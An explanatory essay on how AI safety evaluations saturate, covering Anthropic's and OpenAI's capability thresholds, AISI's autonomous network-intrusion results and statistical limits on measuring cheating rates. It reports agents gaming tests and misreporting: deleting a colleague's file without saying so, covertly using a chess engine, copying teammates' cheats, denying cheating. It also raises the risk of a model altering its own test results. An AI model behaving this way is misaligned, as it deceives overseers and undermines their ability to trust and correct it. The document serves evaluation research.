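Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards once a model crosses certain capability thresholds. The threshold at issue for AI research was the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic could have ruled this out from benchmarks alone if Opus 4.6 had scored below certain levels, but the model had roughly reached them. Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees. None of them believed the model could fully automate such a job with current or near-future harnesses, although some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones.

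The surveyed employees could judge things that the benchmarks left out, such as whether the model would keep a project going for weeks and work well with colleagues. But there were only 16 of them, all at one company, so they may share blind spots, and their employer wanted to release the model. An internal team whose job is to criticise such assessments reviewed the evidence, and Anthropic consulted outside experts. The disagreement about better harnesses is the weakest point, because developers can improve a harness after release without changing the model.

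For biological weapons, the threshold was substantial help to a state programme with moderate resources. Anthropic's automated tests for this threshold were largely saturated, so it relied on trials with people and on experts who probed the model for dangerous help. In a creative biology trial, participants who used the model did about twice as well as those without it, but the expert judges didn't broadly consider any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed. In a specialised virology trial, participants with the model made significantly fewer critical mistakes but still fell short of the level at which Anthropic would have stopped ruling out the danger. Opus 4.6 scored better than Opus 4.5 on the general biology tasks but was slightly less helpful to participants in an expert trial, a limit that the benchmark scores would not have predicted.

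The policy had no formal threshold for hacking. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 had saturated all its hacking tests, with about 100% on Cybench and 66% on CyberGym. The Cybench figure is pass@30, which counts a task as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds. This suits a test meant to rule out an ability, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. Such a test stops being useful once a model scores higher than a model without the ability would, which can happen long before scores reach the maximum. The 66% on CyberGym may already be that high, although it wouldn't count as saturation on a leaderboard.

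Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research or biological threshold, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. It also disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it. Anthropic didn't consider this a significant risk because it had found no sign that the model had dangerous goals. A future model that did have such goals could use the same access to alter its test results.

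Anthropic also prepared for the possibility that its judgement about the AI research threshold was wrong. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. Each report describes the harm a model could do if it pursued goals its developers didn't intend, and the safeguards against that harm. The report must meet the standard for a model that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid depending on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what a model can do.

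### When OpenAI could not rule out the danger

Later in 2026, OpenAI faced the same problem with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which plays the same role as Anthropic's policy, has a "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches this level by either finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

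Before the release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI based the finding on test results and expert assessments, and none of its earlier models had been a candidate for the rating.

Anthropic's benchmarks could no longer show that Opus 4.6 was below the thresholds, so it relied on other evidence to reach that conclusion. OpenAI instead treated its inability to show that Astra was below the Critical level as a finding in itself. That is the more cautious way to handle a saturated rule-out test, but if harmless models also reach the test's ceiling, a developer will put expensive safeguards on models that don't need them, and those safeguards will turn away legitimate users such as security researchers.

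### The network that two models always broke into

In December 2026, AISI published a result that comes closer to showing that a model has an ability. AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted way in.

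EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with its twelfth stopped by an unrelated technical fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Eight months earlier, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists AISI's caveats:

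- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems were watching for attacks and responding to them.
- AISI had switched off one Windows security feature because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software updates dated from before September 2026.
- The models had one narrow goal, on a small network with no real users and no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on.
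- A setup error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

Given these conditions, the result doesn't show that either model could defeat an alert security team or would have succeeded from the starting position AISI intended. It also doesn't apply to the public versions of the models, which have their safeguards on.

The result does show that both models can compromise a network with serious defences, without human help or a route prepared by the designers. One success would have shown that this is possible. Twelve successes in twelve runs also show that it is dependable under these conditions, because a model with a 78% chance of success would complete 12 independent runs only about 5% of the time. The setup error probably doesn't fully explain the result. If GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of the previous generation, had the same extra access, that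 access wasn't enough for it to succeed. The result is also consistent with OpenAI's finding that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. It fits the part of the definition about new attacks from a high-level goal, since the models received only an objective and devised new techniques to reach it. However, a network without active defenders is a weaker target than the definition suggests.

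These conditions weaken the case against the Astra models, but they strengthen the case that GPT-5.6 Sol lacks this ability. A model that fails with its safeguards off, no defenders and a head start would probably also fail under harder conditions. Evaluators who want to rule out a danger should therefore give the model every advantage that an attacker might be able to arrange, while those who want to demonstrate a danger should make the test realistic.

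Evaluations should also allow long runs. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 30 million tokens would have stopped at least half its runs early. The cost was modest, at a median of $168 per run, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Success rates no longer distinguish the two models on Zero Energy, but time and cost still do. Neither time nor cost shows how much harder a network the models could handle. AISI also notes that a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance might improve the results.

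### When rates of misbehaviour approach zero

Other safety tests measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. The best score on these tests is zero, for example no cheating in any run. Evaluators again want to show that something is absent, and the number of runs limits how much they can conclude.

If a model misbehaves at a true rate p, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

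(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an agent has no failures in 300 runs, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. An agent that handles a million tasks a day could still misbehave up to 10,000 times a day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. Each model's score is its average cheating rate across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

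The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be noise, but 0.8% is less precise than it appears. Faisal reports that Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. With one variant per scenario, there would be 125 runs, and one cheat would give exactly 0.8%. Sol's 1.1% isn't a multiple of 0.8%, so at least some scenarios probably have more than one variant. One cheat in 125 independent runs would give an upper bound of 3.7% on the cheating rate, and two in 250 would give 2.5%.

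Repeated runs of one scenario aren't independent, however, because an agent that resists a temptation once will usually resist it again. For predicting behaviour in new situations, the number of scenarios matters more than the number of runs. Even if an agent never cheated in any of 25 scenarios, it could still be prone to cheat in up to 11% of situations of the same kind:

1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.11

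This assumes that the 25 scenarios are a random sample of such situations, but researchers wrote them to test for cheating. The uncertainty about ordinary work is therefore larger, and the cheating rate there could be higher or lower. The average can also hide a concentrated problem. An agent that cheats in 20% of runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 also scores 0.8%.

The tracker can't rank the best models against each other either. Each model would need about 8,000 independent runs for the difference between rates of 0.8% and 1.1% to reach the usual significance threshold. Models that tie near zero on a test of misbehaviour are hard to rank for the same reason as agents that tie near 100% on a coding benchmark.

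A small change in a prompt's wording can greatly change how often a model uses a tool left within its reach. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told GPT-6 Astra that a test would measure its "ability to play chess" and left a chess program within its reach. The model used the program in all 20 runs and never disclosed it. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own thinking, the model used the program in none of 5 runs. The drop is too large to be chance, although a result of 0 in 5 is compatible with a true rate of up to 45%. As with the cabin upgrade in τ²-bench, people can disagree about whether the original behaviour broke a rule.

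A low cheating rate in isolated runs is also poor evidence about how agents behave when they can read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

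Other tests had less comforting results than the top of Gray Swan's table. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models AISI tested on hacking tasks cheated. Most denied it when asked. These results don't contradict Gray Swan's, because they date from July, before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and hacking tasks may reward searching for loopholes more than office work does.

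A low rate can also mean that the grader missed some cases. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) argues that human inspectors and AI judges are both unreliable at spotting this behaviour. Efroni instead puts known loopholes into Terminal-Bench tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count more reliable for the planted loopholes, but an agent may find others. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

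### Comparing the replies

Harder tests are the natural response when models reach a benchmark's ceiling, and they keep results comparable between models, but they may not last. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts spent five months building Zero Energy and that the models solved it the first time AISI tested them. AISI had expected it to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

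Some newer tests are not yet saturated and are still good for measuring progress. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an older set of 22 challenges, of which the model solved 20 at least once. On a newer set called FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of Easy challenges, 30% of Medium, 39% of Hard and none of the Elite ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored between 14% and 17% on the first three levels and also solved no Elite challenge.

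The zero on Elite challenges does not rule out dangerous ability, because a model could do a great deal of harm with the abilities that the Easy and Hard challenges require. A low score can rule it out only if every dangerous model would pass the test, and that becomes less likely each time evaluators make the test harder. If a model has the dangerous ability, no fair test can rule that ability out, and harder tests can only show how far beyond the threshold the model is.

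Experts can consider a whole job and combine different kinds of evidence, as they did for both Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra. But their standards can shift from one model to the next, and outsiders can't repeat their assessments. Their judgement would be easier to trust if the developer wrote down beforehand what would change the experts' minds, and if some of the experts didn't work for the developer.

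For misuse, the real question is how much better people do with the model than without it, and trials with people come closest to answering it. A trial doesn't saturate merely because the model knows the answers. But trials are slow, and Anthropic had to run its own on an earlier version of Opus 4.6. They also depend on volunteers, who may be less skilled or less determined than a real attacker. AISI didn't measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker.

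Field trials can test how much a model helps defenders. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), from Britain's technology ministry (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes weekly sessions in which government staff used leading models to look for flaws in public government code. The two bodies warn that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily lead to finding and fixing real flaws.

Monitoring a model after release can reveal problems that no test anticipated. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of high-risk users and made the model refuse a wider range of hacking requests from accounts OpenAI considers risky. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, the model refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would still have about a 59% chance of at least one succeeding, so OpenAI also needs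 to notice people who keep trying.

Evidence from public reports takes fewer resources to collect. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 user-reported incidents. A language model classed 121 of them as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and the number of runs without an incident is unknown, so evaluators can't use them to calculate a rate of misbehaviour. Evaluators can still use them to identify scenarios that a tracker like Gray Swan's should include.

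Monitoring comes too late for a harm that can't be undone, and it works only while the developer controls access. People can run an open-weight model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it. On 70 short hacking tasks, AISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. If that delay is typical, monitoring a leading model gives defenders only a few months before others can get similar abilities from an unmonitored one. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) addresses the change in risk for all organisations, so the NCSC evidently doesn't expect developers' controls to be enough.

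The safest course for a developer whose rule-out tests have saturated is to assume the model has the ability and assess whether the safeguards would be adequate, as Anthropic does in its sabotage report. Harder tests and trials are still useful for deciding how strong the safeguards need to be, but the release no longer depends on proving that the ability is absent.
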